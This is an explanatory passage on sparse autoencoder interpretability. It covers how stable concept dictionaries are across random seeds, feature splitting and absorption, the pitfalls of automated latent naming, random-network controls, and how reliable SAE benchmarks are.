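Some of the latents that only one run found were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1). The closest latent in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. On average, latents found by more seeds had better descriptions, but a single run evidently misses many readable concepts. A concept's absence from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

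### Making dictionaries more stable

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in image networks. They compare two dictionaries of $k$ directions, $d_i$ and $d'_i$, all of length one, by their average similarity under the best pairing $\pi$:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}|d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}| .$$

TopK autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.54 between seeds on DINOv2. The researchers interpreted this, as a first approximation, as half the concepts reappearing when the seed changes and half being new. The average alone can't establish that, because it would also be 0.54 if every direction had turned by 57°. However, Paulo and Belrose found two groups of similarities, which makes the researchers' interpretation more likely.

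The remedy is to require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so that it lies inside their convex hull. Finding the weights over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 k-means centres. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each direction move slightly outside the hull.

They also tested whether the methods could recover known objects. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each method exactly as many dictionary entries as there were objects. They measured how accurately the best entry for each object showed whether that object was present. The table gives the results for DINOv2, including two variants of NMF that can handle negative activations.

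| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 84% | 0.710 | 80% |
| TopK | 90% | 0.542 | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 90% | 0.539 | 80% |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.925 | 83% |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.933 | 76% |
| RA-SAE | 89% | 0.927 | 94% |

The most stable method, convex NMF, was the least accurate at detecting objects. Its 76% accuracy is close to the roughly 71% that a detector would get by always answering "absent", if the 12 sets included one of each size from 9 to 20 objects. A method can make the same mistake on every run, so stability alone doesn't show that its concepts are right.

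RA-SAE did well on both measures, but it assumes that concept directions lie in or near the hull of the data. In the earlier example with patches at (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), every weighted average lies between the first two, so the strict version could never return pure stripes, (1, 0), or pure grass, (0, 1), whatever the seed. It still did well on the collages, none of which shows an object alone, perhaps because the constraint applies only to decoder directions and the encoder determines when a latent is on.

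Some of the stability may also come simply from how the runs were initialized. In the researchers' pseudocode, the weights start from the same values every time. If the runs also used the same k-means centres, their dictionaries would have started out identical.

### When the dictionary grows

Increasing the number of concepts can change the boundaries of all of them. Suppose ocean surfaces range evenly from calm (0) to rough (12). K-means with two clusters would divide the range at 6, but with three clusters it would divide it at 4 and 8. The middle cluster would span the boundary at 6, so the three clusters would not be subdivisions of the original two.

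In sparse autoencoders, a larger dictionary may replace one general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a single latent for punctuation might be replaced by separate latents for commas, brackets and question marks. Together, the new latents still cover everything the old one did, but someone looking for "punctuation" now has to find all of them.

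Feature absorption, in which a general latent stays off when a specific one is on, is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for words starting with "L" that may fail to switch on for "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

Training can reward this. Suppose a language model represents "starts with L" and "lion" by directions $a$ and $b$, which are at right angles and have length one, and the activation for the word "lion" is their sum. Two separate latents would each need an amount of 1, and the standard penalty, which adds up the amounts, would be 2. A single latent can do the same job:

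$$a+b=\sqrt2\;\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},$$

where the fraction is a direction of length one, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Under TopK, the single latent leaves a place free for another. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the "L" latent now means "starts with L, except for lion". Its strongest examples might be "lemon" and "ladder", and nothing in them would reveal the exception.

In one TopK autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the latent closest to "starts with s" did not activate on 682 tokens that start with "s". A latent for the fragment "st" activated on 306 of them, but also on "estanding". Across the autoencoders they studied, about half the tokens that activated such absorbing latents began with a different letter. Absorption may therefore come from overlap between two of the autoencoder's own concepts rather than from a special case taking over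 part of a general rule.

Absorption is probably not the main reason that different seeds produce different concepts, because the settings that increase absorption don't consistently reduce the overlap between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point instead to the training objective, which has many solutions that training can converge to.

### How a latent gets its name

The researchers who introduced ACE named its clusters themselves, but a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents has too many to name by hand. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a common automated procedure. They collect up to 15 passages in which a latent is most active. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. A second copy of the model reads the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent,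 and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5.

Testing a description on equal numbers of active and inactive passages makes false alarms look rarer than they are. Suppose a latent is active in one passage out of 1,000, and its description leads to the right prediction for 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. The description would score 0.9 on the balanced test. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged passages would be active. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for the letter "b". A rule for when the latent is active scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was 0.55.

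Looking only at the strongest examples causes a different mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates it with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet".

| Proposed name | Active pictures that fit the name | Pictures fitting the name that are active | Overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
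| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that are active and fit the name, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. Someone who sees only the active pictures can't tell "pet" from the broader "animal", because both names fit all of them. Checking only the pictures that fit a name can't rule out "dog", which is too narrow, because every dog picture is active.

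### Names that belong to another concept

A name can also be wrong because the latent covers a neighbouring concept better than the intended one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with partly overlapping artificial clusters. For each cluster, they selected the group of latents that matched it best, then named that group after the cluster it matched with the highest F1 score. The group would always get the original cluster's name if naming simply reversed the selection.

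A cluster is a "parent" if the region where all its latents are active contains the whole of another cluster, its "child". The name was wrong in 83% of cases for parents with ReLU and 80% with TopK, compared with 2.5% and 4.8% for children. "Parent" and "child" describe only the geometry, since none of the clusters was a subtype of another.

A one-dimensional example shows the cause. If one cluster lies at 1 and another at 3, with everything else at zero or below, a ReLU latent that switches on above 0.5 activates on all of the first cluster, but also on all of the second. Similarly, in the experiment, the regions for inner clusters contained 92–95% of their neighbours further out, while the regions for outer clusters contained 70–73% of their inner neighbours. Naming the latent from its strongest examples would probably make things worse, because the cluster at 3 activates it more strongly.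 An analyst would see only examples from the second cluster and would not learn that the latent also activates on the first.

In Gemma-2-2B, the best latent for a letter matched the words beginning with it in only 5% of cases. The latents tended to include words with the letter in second place, so "has this letter near the start" would often be a better description than "begins with this letter". No rule the researchers tried captured these latents completely, though.

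Hierarchies of latents can mislead in the same way. When most of one latent's tokens also belonged to a second, fairly specific latent, the second was in 70% of cases a broader category that included the first. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media, but the latents for weekdays fell outside the one for "time". A concept hierarchy built from such a dictionary would be right in many places, but some concepts would sit where people don't expect them.

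### Readable concepts in a random network

If descriptions that predict activity were evidence that a network had learned something, an untrained network should produce few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. They also tested Pythia models before any training.

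A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens activated those latents. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word received new random numbers each time it appeared.

Random weights can leave a lot of structure in place. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, where most of the amounts in $z$ are zero. Multiplying it by a table of random weights $W$ gives

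$$Wx=(WD)z .$$

The directions have changed, but the same few amounts describe the result. The word "dragon" also starts from the same list of numbers each time it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for it even if the network has learned nothing about dragons. Describing that latent as "the word dragon" would be correct. The experiment therefore undermines the inference from "this latent is easy to describe" to "the network learned this concept", but it doesn't show that the descriptions are false.

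One measure did differ between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the tokens that activated each latent, which is zero if the tokens are all the same and three bits if they are spread evenly over eight different ones. In trained networks, this entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way.

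In contrast, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a fork, needn't be rare. They claim only that average scores aren't enough to prove that autoencoders learn something from trained networks, not that autoencoders learn nothing.

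### Random directions in a trained network

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by leaving Gemma-2-2B unchanged and keeping parts of the autoencoder random. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had fixed random encoder directions, and a "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at least 0.8.

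In the main comparison, the constrained autoencoders scored lower than normal ones on descriptions (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on detecting known concepts with one latent (0.69 compared with 0.72). They scored higher on editing facts without disturbing related ones (0.73 compared with 0.72). The editing test checks, for example, whether changing latents can switch the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while its output for the city's language stays French.

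The word "random" makes these results sound more damaging than they are. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen version, whose directions can turn by 37°. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a direction at the limit could be

$$0.8\times\text{random}+0.6\times\text{learned},$$

and its encoder was free to learn too. With fixed random decoder directions, the editing score was only 0.57–0.62. With fixed random encoder directions, about 30% of latents still had description scores above 0.7. That last result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on names, because training could adjust only the thresholds of those encoders.

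They also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. When all directions were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the rarest latents were likewise the ones that no other seed found. A single dictionary is therefore least dependable for rare concepts, such as an unusual artefact in medical images.

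### A coherent concept without a name

A latent that looks like a mixture might still represent a single concept in the model. Zhang and colleagues cite Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, whose 2025 paper *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* argues that machines have concepts for which people have no words. They also cite Cammarata, who argued in 2026 that units which seem to mix several concepts often detect a single coherent pattern. On this view, people may call a latent "mixed" partly because they have no word for what it detects.

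Some of the results in Gemma-2-2B fit this view. Zhang and colleagues looked at where pairs of latents were active together. A latent for forms of "add" and another for sorting verbs were both active on "add", "insert" and "delete". English has no everyday word for that group, but programmers would see the connection, and a simple rule for it had an F1 score of 0.94. Other pairs were active together 18 times as often as expected, yet the tokens they shared had no apparent meaning.

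The defence that a nameless latent may represent a concept nobody has a word for could excuse any latent. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of examples, and by that definition every set of tokens is a concept. To count as a coherent concept, a nameless latent should at least reappear when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed and affect the model's output consistently. A latent that does neither is more likely to be a by-product of the autoencoder than a concept without a name. People could study a latent that passes both tests and name it, as scientists do with other unfamiliar patterns.

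### Can the scores be trusted?

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the "pet" example into two tests for the measures used to score names. The first test randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific, and the second adds labels, which makes it too general. A useful measure should score both altered versions lower than the correct one. Only five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap in the table, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Checking only the strongest examples failed, as did checking a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones. The researchers describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a measure can detect wrong labels and still be a poor guide in other ways.

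Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. He scored the same autoencoder five times, changing only the seed of the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two autoencoders scored once each must differ by about

$$2.78\times\sqrt2\times s\approx3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For Targeted Probe Perturbation, which checks whether removing a concept's latents harms the detection of that concept and no other, the required difference was 0.083 when the test removed 50 latents. The average score was only 0.094, so one autoencoder would have to score nearly twice as high as another for a single comparison to mean much.

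This test and another, Spurious Correlation Removal, had a worse fault. With 500 latents removed, both gave autoencoders lower scores as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends against using either test to judge autoencoders.

Chanin's figures also help interpret the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, who used the same layer of the same model. The smallest reliable difference in his figures was 0.016 for descriptions and 0.035 for detecting a concept with one latent. By that standard, their gap of 0.03 in descriptions is probably real, but their gap of 0.03 in detection could be noise. This is only a rough guide, because Chanin measured a different autoencoder and his figures don't include the variation between training runs.

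Variation between seeds can change which design scores best. Chanin trained four similar designs with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance would produce. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different design scored best with each seed. The most reliable measure of concepts was a probing test that uses the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, compared with five tasks in the older version. However, it covers only concepts that people have already labelled.

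### Can people predict what the network will do?

An automated description score measures how well a language model can predict one latent's activations from its description. People usually want an explanation to help them predict the network's behavior, and a correct description helps little with that if the latent hardly affects the network's answer.

The user studies described earlier had mixed results. CRAFT's explanations helped people a lot with the biased classifier of huskies and wolves, but little or not at all with leaves and foxes. The husky case was probably the easiest because the classifier had a strong bias that an explanation could reveal at a glance. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, lists of concepts did only slightly better than example pictures.

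These studies also tested explanations from only one run. To find out whether reproducibility matters to users, researchers could show two groups concepts from different random seeds and compare their predictions on the same new pictures. If the groups disagreed about what the network would do, at least one would have learned something false from concepts that looked readable.
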